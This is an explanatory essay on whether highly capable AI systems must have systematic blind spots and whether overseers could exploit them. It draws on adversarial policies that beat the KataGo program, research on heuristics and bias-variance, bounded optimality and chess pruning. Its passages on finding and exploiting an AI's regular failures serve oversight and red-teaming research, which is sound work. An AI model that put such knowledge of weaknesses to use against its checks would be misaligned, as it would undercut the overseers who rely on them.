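# Must capable agents have systematic blind spots, and can overseers exploit them?

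## What a blind spot is and why capable AI might have one

The computer program KataGo plays the board game Go better than any human professional. According to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against it by following a plan that a second program helped find.

Researchers call a class of situations a blind spot if an AI system regularly errs in them despite performing well overall. The class must be describable, either in advance or after discovery. The term comes from the human eye, where the optic nerve leaves a small patch of the retina without receptors and people hardly ever notice the gap. Overall performance, or capability, here means average performance over the tasks a system meets, so it can change with the mix of tasks even if the system stays the same.

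Psychologists and statisticians have long known that people and animals often predict well by ignoring information, and that the same shortcuts make them fail in systematic ways. AI safety researchers want to know whether this also holds for AI systems that outperform their overseers. An overseer is a person, an institution or a trusted AI that checks another AI system and can correct it. Knowing where a system fails could help an overseer test or contain it, but it could also help an attacker break it.

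### What counts as a blind spot

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) gives a simple example. A classifier learns to tell cats from dogs using a skewed set of pictures, then labels white dogs as cats. The error recurs across a class with a short description, "white dogs". The classifier assigns high confidence to these wrong answers, so a user who reviews only the doubtful cases will never find the error.

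For image classifiers there is a formal definition, by Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*. Let *f* be the classifier, *D* a set of labelled images, and *p* some measure of performance. A subset Ψ of *D* is a blind spot if its images share a concept that people can understand and

*p*(*f*, Ψ) ≪ *p*(*f*, *D* ∖ Ψ),

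which means that *f* does much worse inside Ψ than outside it. How much worse is a matter of judgement. The demand for a shared concept is essential, because without it every imperfect system would have a blind spot: collect all its mistakes into one set, and its accuracy on that set is zero by construction. Plumb and colleagues illustrate the trap with a classifier that is right on 90% of pictures of zebras with people. A search method that returned only the other 10% could persuade its user that the classifier fails on all such pictures.

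Random error is the easiest thing to mistake for a blind spot, and the obvious check is to repeat the question and vary it. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, did this with 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of single tries correctly. The chance of getting sixteen tries right, four on each variant in a family, averaged 85.8%. Suppose every try had an independent 97% chance of success. Sixteen in a row would then come off only about 61% of the time (0.97 to the sixteenth power). The real figure is a good deal higher, so the errors must bunch together in some families and leave others alone. On the other hand, none of the five models failed any family completely. Their errors look like weak spots with a fair amount of chance on top, and "regularly" in the definition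 has to be a matter of degree. (Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the rates are no guide to ordinary use.)

Missing input is a different problem, although some researchers also call it a blind spot. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses the term for regions where an agent makes unexpected errors because its training environment differs from the real world, and focuses on agents whose representation of the world leaves out something important. For example, a delivery robot whose sensors give identical readings for wet and icy roads may skid on ice repeatedly. It needs a better sensor, because no cleverer use of those readings would tell the two roads apart. KataGo, by contrast, receives the position of every stone on the board.

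Regret is how far an agent's performance falls short of the best achievable on the same task. Someone who calls a fair coin correctly half the time has a mediocre score but zero regret, because nobody could do better with the same information. The robot also has no regret if it drives as well as its sensors permit. A Go program that loses from a winning position has a lot of regret.

If every system and every person does badly on a set of research problems, the low scores mostly reflect the difficulty of the problems. Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore compare models with people in *Blind-Spots-Bench*. They asked students for questions that seem easy to humans but that leading models had failed, then removed those that turned out to be too hard for humans. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) reported a very large gap between people and models on 17 kinds of visual task,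 such as counting the separate regions in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6% and got nothing right on 11 of the 17 tasks. Claude Fable 5, which has strong results in reasoning and coding, scored 3.5%. The human result shows that the pictures contain the answers, but not how much of the detail survives when a model converts a picture into its internal form.

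Whether people find a task easy is a convenient but imperfect test for a blind spot, because people might share the blind spot and find the task hard too. The definition requires only that the system do poorly on the task compared with how well it does elsewhere.

### How a high average can hide a regular failure

Two systems can each succeed on 99.9% of the cases they meet but fail in different ways. One makes errors at random, in one case out of a thousand, across all the kinds of cases it handles. The other always fails on one recognisable class, which makes up one case in a thousand, and is perfect on everything else.

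| | Errors scattered at random | Errors all in one class |
|---|---|---|
| Success over all cases | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Success on the rare class | 99.9% | 0% |
| Chance that three tries at a case from the class all fail | one in a billion | certain |
| Success when an opponent chooses the case | 99.9% | 0% |

The two systems are equally capable by the definition above and have the same average regret, but they differ in the worst case. Retrying, or taking a vote among several runs, removes nearly all of the first system's errors and none of the second's.

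The arithmetic behind this is short. If a class makes up a share *q* of all cases, and the system succeeds on a share *b* of that class and a share *a* of everything else, then

overall success = (1 − *q*) × *a* + *q* × *b*.

It follows that *q* × (1 − *b*) can never exceed the overall failure rate. At 99.9% overall success, a system can fail on every case in a class that makes up one in a thousand cases, or on a tenth of the cases in a class that makes up one in a hundred. A high average limits the product of a blind spot's frequency and severity, but not its severity alone. As capability increases, the remaining blind spots have to become rarer or milder, but they need not disappear until the average reaches 100%.

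Ordinary testing is a poor way to find such a class. A tester who draws a thousand cases at random has about a 37% chance of drawing none from it. If the tester does draw one, the result is a single failure in a thousand, which the first system would typically produce too.

Real networks can have blind spots like this. Plumb and colleagues trained image classifiers to detect squares, but mislabeled every training image in certain groups, such as those with both a square and a circle. The trained networks were correct about 99% of the time outside these groups and almost never inside them. Since the researchers created these blind spots deliberately, the experiment is evidence that a network can contain one, but not that normal training produces any. *The Spotlight* (2021) is more useful on that second question. It searches existing models for clusters of inputs they handle badly, using the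 fact that similar inputs tend to have similar representations in a network's last hidden layer. It finds coherent areas of weakness in image classifiers, language models and recommender systems. According to the paper, developers would have trouble listing such areas beforehand, because a vision model might do badly on a pose, background or kind of lighting that nobody had thought to check.

### Heuristics, human and otherwise

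Capable systems probably rely on heuristics, which is one reason to expect them to have blind spots. A heuristic is a decision procedure that ignores part of the available information. *Heuristics & Biases*, a reference page on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, distinguishes heuristics from biases, which are the errors that heuristics can produce. It gives the example of a volleyball player, who shouldn't calculate the ball's trajectory during a match even if they know the mathematics. A rough method gets the player to the ball in time, but in some situations it will put them in the wrong place.

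The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong considered the implications for AI in September 2015, in a short post on the forum LessWrong, *Biased AI heuistics* [sic]. Critics of the idea of superintelligence had objected that it treats intelligence as ideal Bayesian reasoning, in which an agent revises its probabilities exactly as the evidence warrants, and ignores the practical limits on real reasoners. Armstrong granted the point and asked what would happen if somebody built an extremely capable AI that was full of heuristics. People understand idealised agents, and they understand human biases fairly well, but an AI with biases unlike human ones might be much harder to predict or control.

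The post's example is an AI that changes its views too fast. Suppose the AI considers two hypotheses equally likely, then sees evidence that favours one of them by two to one. A Bayesian reasoner would move to 67% for that hypothesis, while an AI that counted the evidence twice would move to 80%. An overseer who knew about the double counting could easily undo it. But Armstrong was concerned about a bias that varies between subject areas and between types of new information. The overseer would then have to measure the distortion for each combination, and could not safely apply the correction for one combination to another.

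An AI with a blind spot need not perform badly. When a commenter remarked that humans function perfectly well with biases, Armstrong replied that he was assuming the AI also functioned at a high level, "despite/because of its biases", and that the difficulty was ensuring that it behaved well.

Another commenter started from the same premise but concluded that an AI built from heuristics might be more predictable than an ideal agent. Designers use heuristics because an ideal agent's behaviour in a complex world is too hard to compute. Since heuristics are easier to compute, perhaps a third party could compute them too.

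The reply is good but limited, because the results of an easily applied rule are easy to predict only for someone who knows the rule. Once somebody has extracted the rule "white animals are cats", they can easily predict the classifier's mistakes. Armstrong had in mind heuristics that nobody programmed, which might arise from efficient machine learning. A developer can always run a copy of the system to see what it does with a given input, but this tests one input at a time and doesn't describe the class of inputs on which the system fails. The commenter saw this difficulty too, and asked what would distinguish a heuristic from anything else a system learns if nobody could predict its effects without running the system. Shortcuts help the overseer when someone can state them in a form much simpler than the whole system. Finding out how often that is possible requires experiments.

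### Three questions and three senses of "must"

Armstrong and the commenter disagreed about prediction, but both assumed that the AI has heuristics. Whether a highly capable system must have blind spots is a separate question. A second question is who can predict where the blind spots are: the developer, a less capable overseer, an attacker with plenty of computing power, or perhaps the system itself. A third is whom they help. An overseer might build a test around something an AI cannot notice, but an overseer that is itself an AI might miss the same things as the system it checks.

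Much of the disagreement over the first question comes from the word "must". In its strictest sense, it means that the idea of a highly capable system without blind spots is logically contradictory. Small tasks involve no such contradiction. A program that stores the correct move for every position in noughts and crosses has no blind spots and no regret. Anyone who claims logical necessity for harder tasks therefore needs a proof based on some property that those tasks have and noughts and crosses lacks.

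"Must" can also mean that limited resources make blind spots unavoidable. Such limits are the subject of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, which describes models of effective behaviour that weaken or reject the conditions of perfect rationality. Go has roughly 10^172 possible positions, far too many for any machine to store. Because optimal play is intractable, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022), the research behind Pelrine's wins, took it as known in advance that KataGo "must have weak spots". This is a convincing argument that the program makes errors somewhere, but not yet that it has blind spots. A system with far less memory than there are situations has to treat many situations alike, and when some of those call for different actions, its errors will come in groups. That seems likely, but it does not guarantee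 that a person could describe the groups.

In the weakest sense, "must" means that present training methods tend to produce blind spots. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that the best Go programs fail to represent stones arranged in a ring, which human amateurs recognize easily. The weakness remained when they replaced the type of neural network. By elimination, they identified self-play as a likely cause, since playing only against copies of itself gives a program little incentive to explore unfamiliar positions, but they did not test this directly. If they are right, a different way of training might remove the weakness without more computing power.

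An overseer who plans to rely on a blind spot should care a great deal about which sense applies, because a weakness that comes from training can disappear in the next model. In October 2025, leading chatbots failed the student questions that Santelmo and colleagues had collected. By July 2026, GPT-5.5 was correctly answering about 84% of the text-only questions and about 59% of those with images, though some of the original failures may have been bad luck on a single try.

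## How ignoring information can improve predictions

Some psychologists who study heuristics claim that ignoring information can make predictions more accurate, even when gathering and processing that information takes no effort. If that held in general, a more capable system would have no reason to give up its shortcuts and would keep whatever blind spots came with them. By contrast, if a system has blind spots only because limited memory forces it to treat many situations alike, more memory and computing time should gradually remove them.

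In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) call these cases less-is-more effects, meaning that extra information or computation makes the answer worse. This differs from the usual explanation of heuristics as a trade-off, in which someone accepts a slightly worse answer because a better one would take too long. More information does harm only beyond some point, so the effect doesn't mean that people predict best when they know least.

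### Tallying and take-the-best

Most of the evidence comes from questions about which of two things scores higher on some quantity. For example, somebody might have to say which of two cities has more people, knowing only a few yes-or-no facts about each, such as whether it has a top-league football team. Psychologists call these facts cues.

The standard statistical method here is multiple regression, which gives each cue the weight that makes the weighted sum fit past cases as closely as possible, allowing for overlap between cues. Tallying treats all cues equally. It counts the cues in favour of each option and chooses the option with more. In the 1970s the psychologist Robin Dawes and others found that equal weights predicted almost as well as regression, and sometimes better. Gigerenzer and Brighton recount that when Dawes presented this at conferences, distinguished members of the audience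 told him it was "impossible".

Take-the-best also does away with most of the cues. It ranks them by validity, which is how often a cue points to the right answer when it points anywhere:

*v* = *R* / (*R* + *W*),

where *R* is the number of pairs in which the cue favours the correct option and *W* the number in which it favours the wrong one. Pairs with the same value on both sides don't count. Among the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, for instance, take every pair in which one city has a top-league team and the other has none. The city with the team is larger in 87% of them, so this cue has a validity of 0.87. The heuristic then has three rules:

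1. Search rule: go through the cues in order of validity, starting with the highest.
2. Stopping rule: stop at the first cue on which the two options differ.
3. Decision rule: choose the option with the positive value on that cue.

*Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996) lists nine cues for all 83 cities, so a reader can work an example by hand. The table shows three of the cities.

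| Cue | Validity | Hamburg | Cologne | Stuttgart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 1.00 | no | no | no |
| Former exposition site | 0.91 | yes | yes | yes |
| Top-league football team | 0.87 | yes | yes | yes |
| On the Intercity rail line | 0.78 | yes | yes | yes |
| State capital | 0.77 | yes | no | yes |
| One-letter licence plate | 0.75 | no | yes | yes |
| University | 0.71 | yes | yes | yes |
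| In the industrial belt | 0.56 | no | no | no |
| Formerly in East Germany | 0.51 | no | no | no |
| Population | | 1,652,363 | 953,551 | 579,988 |

The first four cues have the same value for Hamburg and Cologne, so the search goes on. The fifth cue separates them because Hamburg is a state capital and Cologne is not. The search stops there, leaving the last four cues unused, and gives the correct answer, Hamburg. Tallying gives each city five points, so the person has to guess.

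The state-capital cue also determines the answer for Cologne and Stuttgart, but it wrongly favors Stuttgart, which has over 370,000 fewer inhabitants. (Tallying fails too, by six points to five.) The same cue puts Stuttgart ahead of Frankfurt and Dortmund, which are also larger. These errors are completely regular, so anyone who has the cue table and the populations can list them. The commenter on Armstrong's post hoped for this kind of prediction, which depends on knowing the rule.

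Gigerenzer and Goldstein found an unusual less-is-more effect when they simulated people who had heard of only some of the cities. These simulated people assumed that a city they recognised was larger than one they didn't. A survey of 26 students in Chicago had suggested that this assumption would be right about 80% of the time. Someone who recognises half the cities and knows nothing else about them can use it on about half the pairs and must guess on the rest, so they get 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65% right. Someone who recognises all 83 but knows nothing else about them has to guess every time and gets 50% right. The extra knowledge hurts only because it removes the useful signal of which names are familiar. A person who also remembered how often they had come across each name could keep much of that signal.

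### The contest with regression

The validities in the table come from the same 83 cities that the heuristic has to judge. A harder test is cross-validation, where researchers fit a method to some of the cases and score it on the others. Gigerenzer and Brighton report 20 such comparisons, which Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein ran in 1999. The questions came from psychology, biology, sociology and economics. One was which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. Half the datasets came from a textbook on regression.

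Regression best matched the cases it was fitted to, but it was the least accurate on new cases, with about 68% correct, against 69% for tallying and 71% for take-the-best. Take-the-best looked up 2.4 cues per decision on average, while the other two looked up 7.7. Take-the-best beat regression by only three percentage points, but experienced decision theorists had expected it to lose by five to ten, and none had guessed that it would win.

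Using fewer cues saves effort only at the moment of decision, because somebody has to rank the cues first. With 83 cities and nine cues, that takes up to 30,627 comparisons (3,403 pairs times nine). This is an objection to the claim that the heuristic takes little computation, but it doesn't explain why the heuristic predicts well.

Take-the-best may have beaten regression only because regression is a weak method. In 2003 Nick Chater and colleagues tried stronger methods on the city question, including a small neural network, and found that take-the-best kept up with them only when the training sample was small or moderate. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, Chater's group had scored each method on all the cities, including those it had trained on, which favours methods that memorise. Under cross-validation, which scores each method only on cities left out of its training, take-the-best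 beat every other method at every sample size.

The most telling comparison is with a modified version of take-the-best. The ordinary version ranks each cue independently of the others. The modified version recalculates a cue's validity using only the pairs that earlier cues have left undecided, because those are the only pairs the cue will be used to decide. It fits past data better, but on the city question it predicted less accurately than the ordinary version and no better than the more complicated methods. Both versions use the same cues and the same stopping rule, so the recalculation must have made the predictions worse.

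### Why a biased method can predict better

The explanation rests on a standard result in statistics. Imagine training the same method many times, each time on a different random sample of the same size. The predictions will differ from sample to sample. Bias is the gap between their average and the truth. Variance measures how far single predictions scatter around that average. Noise is the part of the outcome that nobody could predict. Then

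total error = (bias)² + variance + noise.

The outcome is *h* + *ε*, where *h* is the true value and *ε* is noise that averages zero. If *f* is the prediction from one sample and *f̄* is the average prediction over all samples, the error is (*h* − *f̄*) + (*f̄* − *f*) + *ε*. Squaring this and averaging over samples leaves only the three squared terms, because *f̄* − *f* and *ε* are independent and each average zero.

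Under this equation, a biased method can have a smaller error than an unbiased one. A forecaster who is always two degrees too low has a squared error of 4. A forecaster who is three degrees too high on half the days and three degrees too low on the rest is right on average, and so has no bias, but has a squared error of 9.

Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate this with London's daily temperatures for the year 2000. They drew random samples of 30 days and fitted polynomial curves to them. A polynomial of degree 1 is a straight line, and each further degree allows the curve another bend. The fit to the sampled days improved with every degree, but the error on the other days fell until degree 4 and then rose. A curve of degree 12 has enough bends to pass close to a chance cold spell in the sample, and it will then be wrong about the days around it.

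Nobody knows London's true temperature pattern, so nobody can separate bias from variance there. *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma* (Brighton and Gigerenzer, 2012) describes a second, invented case in which the true pattern is a known degree-3 curve and each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of two degrees Fahrenheit. Straight lines and degree-2 curves are biased because they can't match the true curve's shape, however many samples they are fitted to. Curves of degree 3 or more are unbiased, but variance rises with the degree, and by degree 10 it is so large that the biased degree-2 curve predicts better. Degree 3 predicts best, though a forecaster who didn't know the true curve wouldn't know to choose it.

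Bias resembles a blind spot because it is an error that recurs whatever sample a model is trained on. A designer who accepts some bias to reduce variance may improve average performance while making the remaining errors more regular, and so easier for an opponent to find. High variance can also produce blind spots. Variance describes how errors differ across possible training runs, but people use one trained model at a time, and that model can repeat a mistake caused by its particular training sample whenever the same input returns. An overseer can predict errors due to bias by studying the method, and these errors should reappear when somebody retrains the system. Errors due to variance are specific to one model, so the overseer has to find them by testing it. Some language models also give different answers to the same question on repeated runs, which adds another source of variance.

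### Where the heuristics fail

Gigerenzer and Brighton split take-the-best's error into the components above in two artificial environments, and did the same for the version that recalculates validities. Bias did not explain either version's results. In one environment, where every cue was perfectly valid but some separated more pairs than others, ordinary take-the-best won because it had lower variance.

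Take-the-best did worse than its rival in the other environment, where the cues were uncorrelated and their importance fell off steeply. With weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, for example, the later cues can never outweigh a lead on the first. Take-the-best is unbiased in this environment because it stops at the first cue on which the options differ, but it had higher variance than its rival. A heuristic can therefore match the structure of a problem exactly and still do worse than a method that uses more computation.

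Gigerenzer and Brighton therefore want researchers to ask where a given heuristic works. They call the match between a procedure and its environment ecological rationality. Earlier research had found that tallying does well when the outcome is hard to predict, there are ten or fewer cases per cue, and the cues overlap. Take-the-best tends to do well when observations are few and noisy.

Brighton (2020), in *Statistical foundations of ecological rationality*, gives an example in which the number of observations determines which of two methods is more accurate. A burglar in Baltimore County committed 15 burglaries while living at one address, and both methods estimate where he lived from the crime locations. One takes their midpoint. The other builds a map of probabilities, assuming that offenders commit fewer crimes the further they are from home. With all 15 locations, the map is almost exactly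 right and the midpoint is about 1.5 kilometres off. With fewer than nine, the midpoint is closer on average. Its bias hardly changes with the sample, while the map's estimates vary widely when there are few locations. Brighton chose this one burglar to illustrate the point, so the threshold of nine doesn't generalise.

### Heuristics as extreme priors

The strongest challenge to less-is-more is that simple rules do beat regression, but this doesn't show any benefit in ignoring information. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a set of beliefs about what is likely before any data arrive, and revises it as the data come in. The stronger the prior, the more data it takes to shift it. *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018) proves that Bayesian learning turns into tallying or take-the-best as certain priors become infinitely strong.

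Their proof for tallying starts from ridge regression, a common way of restraining regression. Instead of only minimising the squared error on past cases, it minimises

squared error + *θ* × (sum of the squared weights).

When *θ* is zero, this is ordinary regression. A larger *θ* pulls all the weights towards zero, which is mathematically the same as starting from a prior belief that the weights are small. Parpart and colleagues also assume that the learner knows each cue's direction in advance, for example that a higher place in the league never makes a football team less likely to win. As the prior gets stronger, every weight shrinks towards zero, but the ratios between the weights approach one. The overall size of the weights doesn't affect a choice between two options, so in the limit the learner is tallying, which means adding up equally weighted cues whatever the data were.

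For take-the-best, Parpart and colleagues use a prior that suppresses the learner's adjustments for overlap between cues but doesn't affect each cue's own connection with the outcome. With no prior, the model is ordinary regression. With an infinitely strong one, each cue gets the weight it would have if it were the only cue, which is 2*v* − 1. The football cue, with a validity of 0.87, would get 0.74, and the state-capital cue would get 0.54. The model then follows the single strongest signal, which must come from the most valid cue on which the options differ. They add this last step as a separate decision rule, so the prior explains why take-the-best ignores overlap between cues, but not why it ignores all the cues after the first one that decides.

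This construction puts regression at one end of a scale and a heuristic at the other, with every degree of compromise in between. Parpart and colleagues ran the models on the 20 datasets that had made the heuristics famous, training them on 10, 20 or 115 pairs. They found less-is-more effects. With the two smaller samples, take-the-best beat ordinary regression in 18 of the 20 datasets and tallying beat it in 11. But priors of intermediate strength predicted best in all 20. (For the take-the-best version, they write more cautiously in the appendix that the peak is "usually" in the middle.) These intermediate models reduce the influence of unreliable information without discarding it. If Parpart and colleagues are right, the heuristics beat ordinary regression because it fits small samples too closely.

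They also tested the effect of more training data, using prices for 22 houses and ten cues such as the number of bedrooms. Take-the-best predicted better than regression after training on 20 pairs of houses, but regression predicted better after training on 100 pairs. All the pairs came from the same 22 houses, though, so a house in a test pair had often appeared in training with a different partner. In other simulations, Parpart and colleagues held back whole houses or cities instead of pairs, and this hurt regression more than it hurt the heuristics. The theory of variance predicts that regression will overtake take-the-best as training data increases, but the sample size at which this happens depends partly on how the researchers divide the data.

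Another reason for caution about the result on all 20 datasets is that Parpart and colleagues used accuracy on the test pairs to identify the best strength for the prior, which varied between datasets. This shows that a better compromise exists, but a learner with only ten examples still has to find it, and trying different strengths on so few examples adds variance. Tallying with known directions has nothing to tune. However, the best strength stayed roughly the same as the sample grew, so a learner might be able to carry it over from similar problems.

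Brighton's paper came out two years later and is the fullest defence from the heuristics side, though it argues against Bayesian theories of rationality in general. A Bayesian solution is optimal relative to a model of how the world produces the data. Brighton argues that nobody knows enough about finance or crime to write down such a model, so calling a solution optimal replaces the problem with an easier one. In Brighton's view, researchers should then drop the idea of an optimum and test which procedure predicts best. Brighton cites a study of how shops and airlines can tell which customers will buy again. A model with assumptions about purchasing and dropout rates was right for 75% of clothing customers, 74% of airline customers and 77% of music customers. Managers' rule of thumb, that a customer who has bought nothing for a certain number of months is lost, was right for 83%, 77% and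 77%.

This is a fair warning about models with false assumptions, but it doesn't overturn the main finding of Parpart and colleagues. They compared predictions on real data too, and the intermediate models predicted best. Brighton also says that simple models don't always predict better, and lists penalizing weights and averaging many complex models among the other ways to reduce variance. Both sides agree that a learner with little data needs to reduce variance, but they disagree about whether ignoring some information outright is ever the best way to do it.

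*When Ignorance is Bliss*, by Grünwald and Halpern, describes a setting in which an agent can predict better by ignoring information. The agent uses a range of probabilities instead of a single set. Suppose it knows that one coin is fair but has no idea how another is weighted. Someone tosses both and announces that they landed the same way up. Before the announcement, the chance of heads on the fair coin was exactly 50%. Now it equals the chance of heads on the unknown coin, which could be anything from 0% to 100%. An agent that guards against the worst case would have done better to ignore the announcement. This benefit comes from how the agent represents its uncertainty, since an agent that starts with a single prior treating heads and tails alike stays at 50% and loses nothing by using the announcement.

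### More data and larger models

The argument from variance is strongest when data are scarce, but large AI systems have plenty. A language model trains on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and a Go program can play as many games against itself as its computers allow. With that much data, variance causes little error, so ignoring dependencies between cues reduces accuracy. Less-is-more effects in 20 small datasets are therefore weak evidence that a highly capable AI must ignore information.

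They are still relevant, because data can be plentiful overall but scarce where it matters. If a class makes up one in a hundred thousand cases, a million training examples will contain only about ten from it. For that class, the learner is about as badly off as someone judging house prices from a handful of houses. Change causes a similar problem. To take an example of Brighton's, if banks begin to fail for new reasons after a reform, more data on old failures won't help much.

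Large models also have very many adjustable weights, but their variance is often smaller than the temperature example would lead us to expect. As a model grows, its error on new cases can fall, rise and then fall again, a pattern researchers call double descent. The error peaks roughly where the model has just enough weights to fit every training example perfectly.

Linear regression is simple enough to show why. In this example, a regression with *p* weights, one for each input, is fitted to *n* = 30 observations. The inputs are independent and normally distributed, and include all the relevant ones. If many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, the regression uses the set whose squares have the smallest sum. Noise in the sample adds an average error of *p*/(*n* − *p* − 1) times the noise variance if *p* is less than *n* − 1, and *n*/(*p* − *n* − 1) times the noise variance if *p* is greater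 than *n* + 1.

| Number of weights | Error added by noise, with 30 observations |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 2.2 |
| 28 | 28 |
| 32 | 30 |
| 60 | 1.0 |
| 300 | 0.1 |

With 30 weights, only one set of weights fits all 30 observations exactly, including their noise, and it often contains huge positive and negative values that nearly cancel out. With 300 weights, infinitely many sets fit exactly, and the fitting procedure can pick one with small values. The noise is then spread across so many weights that it does little harm to predictions on new cases.

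The same formula yields a less-is-more effect without heuristics. When the number of observations increases from 20 to 30 in a model with 32 weights, the error added by noise rises from 1.8 to 30, because the extra observations move the model to the peak. A suitable penalty on large weights, as in ridge regression, flattens most of this peak. This fits Parpart and colleagues' diagnosis that more data did harm because the learner relied on it too heavily.

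Double descent shows that more adjustable weights don't always mean more variance, but the learner is still biased. The procedure above is biased towards small weights, and with 300 weights and 30 observations it recovers on average only a tenth of each true weight. This bias is severe, and the model predicts well only if the bias suits the problem. In neural networks, test error often falls lower in the second descent than in the first, which suggests that training tends to find useful solutions among all those that fit the data.

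Every learner needs some preference of this kind, which researchers call an inductive bias. It is whatever leads the learner to choose one of the many rules that fit everything it has seen. Nine yes-or-no cues, for example, allow 512 different descriptions of a city, and the 83 German cities can cover at most 83 of them. A rule for classifying cities as large or small can label the remaining descriptions, of which there are at least 429, in any way and still fit every known city. The data are therefore not enough to determine which rule is right, and a learner whose preference is wrong for some group of unseen cases will make errors on that group.

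No learner has to neglect a cue completely, however. Suppose two cues always agree in the training data but favour different options in a new case. Take-the-best follows whichever it ranks higher and ignores the other. Ridge regression splits the weight equally between them, so both still count. With a single cue, the weight that ridge regression learns is

(2*v* − 1) × *n* / (*n* + *θ*),

where *n* is the number of training pairs on which the cue differs. Set *θ* at 100. A cue that differs in 10,000 pairs gets 99% of its full weight, and a cue that differs in only ten gets 9%. More examples of the right kind would correct this, whereas no amount of data would make tallying weigh one cue more heavily than another. But until those examples arrive, a model whose only warning of some rare danger is a cue it has met ten times will behave almost as if it were ignoring the warning.

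## Shortcuts that save computation and the errors they leave

More data can correct a badly estimated weight, but it doesn't give an agent more time to decide. The rules of chess leave nothing to estimate, so a program could in principle find the best move in any position by following every line of play to its end. But this might take 10^50 times too long, according to *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995), so any real program has to leave most lines unexamined.

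### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian wanted a standard of rationality that a real machine could meet. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected value given what it has observed, even if no computer could work out that action in time. Bounded optimality instead starts from a particular machine *M* and asks which of the programs that *M* can run, *L*(*M*), scores best on average in a set of environments *E*:

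*l*\* = argmax *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*), over all programs *l* in *L*(*M*).

A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2^(2^26) different programs. At least one of them must be the best at tournament chess on that machine, though nobody knows which.

One of Russell and Subramanian's examples has three decision procedures, with qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and the machine then acts on the best answer it has. Running the three in order scores 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the third never finishes. Running the third first scores only 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. No other order beats 0.25, so the optimal program never gets an answer from its most accurate procedure. Suppose the machine sorts mail, the application they had in mind, and only the third procedure can read a certain style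 of handwriting. The optimal program will then fail on every letter addressed in that style.

Blind spots can survive in an optimal program because *V* is an average. Suppose an extra check would cost *c* on every case, by using up time, and would gain *g* on the share *q* of cases where a shortcut fails. The check raises the average only if

*q* × *g* > *c*.

If the failures are rare enough, the best program for the machine leaves the check out, even if the shortcut fails every time within its class. This program has regret compared with perfect play, but no other program the machine could run does better. Faster hardware lowers *c* and so makes more checks worthwhile.

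In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) apply the same idea to people. They define the best heuristic as the one that maximises the expected value of the result minus a penalty for the time and mental effort it is expected to take. To study a mental ability, they make assumptions about the mind's basic operations and the time and effort they require, derive the best heuristic, and compare it with what people do. They cite an analysis by Thomas Icard and Noah Goodman, which found that it is often best to consider only the one to three most relevant variables.

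This offers a way to predict errors without seeing inside the system. In one study that Lieder and Griffiths describe, a computer derived a rule for low-stakes bets in which one outcome is much more likely than the others. Someone following the rule checks only what each bet pays in that outcome, and takes the first bet that pays enough. A follow-up experiment found that people do use this rule on such bets. Anyone who follows it will overlook a terrible payoff in a less likely outcome, and a bookmaker who had derived the same rule could exploit that.

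An overseer who knew an AI's task and computing budget might try to predict its errors in the same way, but the human results suggest the predictions would be rough. In a study of planning, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time, yet they agreed with the optimal strategy only about 55% of the time. Lieder and Griffiths also allow researchers to revise their assumptions about mental effort when a prediction fails, so a good fit after several revisions is weaker evidence than a successful forecast.

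### Null-move pruning

Chess engines use a shortcut simple enough to understand completely. An engine looks ahead a certain number of plies, or single moves by one side. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, but the engine doesn't have to try them all. It can stop searching a position once it finds that the position is too good for the player to move, because the opponent would have avoided it earlier. The score at which this happens is called β. If the engine tries good moves first, the search grows as if each position had only about six moves (roughly the square root of 35), a number called the effective branching factor.

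Null-move pruning reaches β more cheaply. It rests on the assumption that a player's best move is always better than doing nothing, as David-Tabibi and Netanyahu (2008), in *Verified Null-Move Pruning*, an article that first appeared in 2002, explain. When the engine is due to search a position to depth *d*, it does the following:

1. It lets the side to move pass, which the rules of chess forbid. It skips this step if that side is in check or if the previous move was also a pass.
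2. It searches the resulting position to depth *d* − *R* − 1, where *R* is the depth reduction.
3. If the score is still at least β, it abandons the branch. Otherwise it searches the real moves as usual.

A player who is still far ahead after giving the opponent a free move should be at least as far ahead after making a good move.

With a branching factor of 6, a full search to depth 10 visits about 6^10, or 60 million, positions. If *R* is 2, the engine searches the pass only to depth 7, which takes about 6^7, or 280,000, positions, 216 times fewer. This comparison overstates the saving a little, because a single strong move is enough to reach β. An engine that happened to try that move first would visit about 6^9 positions, 36 times as many as the pass search. A pass search that fails to reach β adds less than half a percent to a full search, so the method can save computation overall even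 if it seldom succeeds.

David-Tabibi and Netanyahu measured the effect on whole searches. The first two columns of results come from 138 tactical problems searched to depth 10, and the last column comes from 434 positions with a forced mate in four moves, searched to depth 8.

| Method | Positions searched | Problems solved, of 138 | Mates found, of 434 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R* = 1 | 11.0 billion | 71 | 433 |
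| *R* = 2 | 1.9 billion | 66 | 385 |
| *R* = 3 | 0.9 billion | 65 | 379 |
| *R* = 3, verified | 1.4 billion | 71 | 431 |

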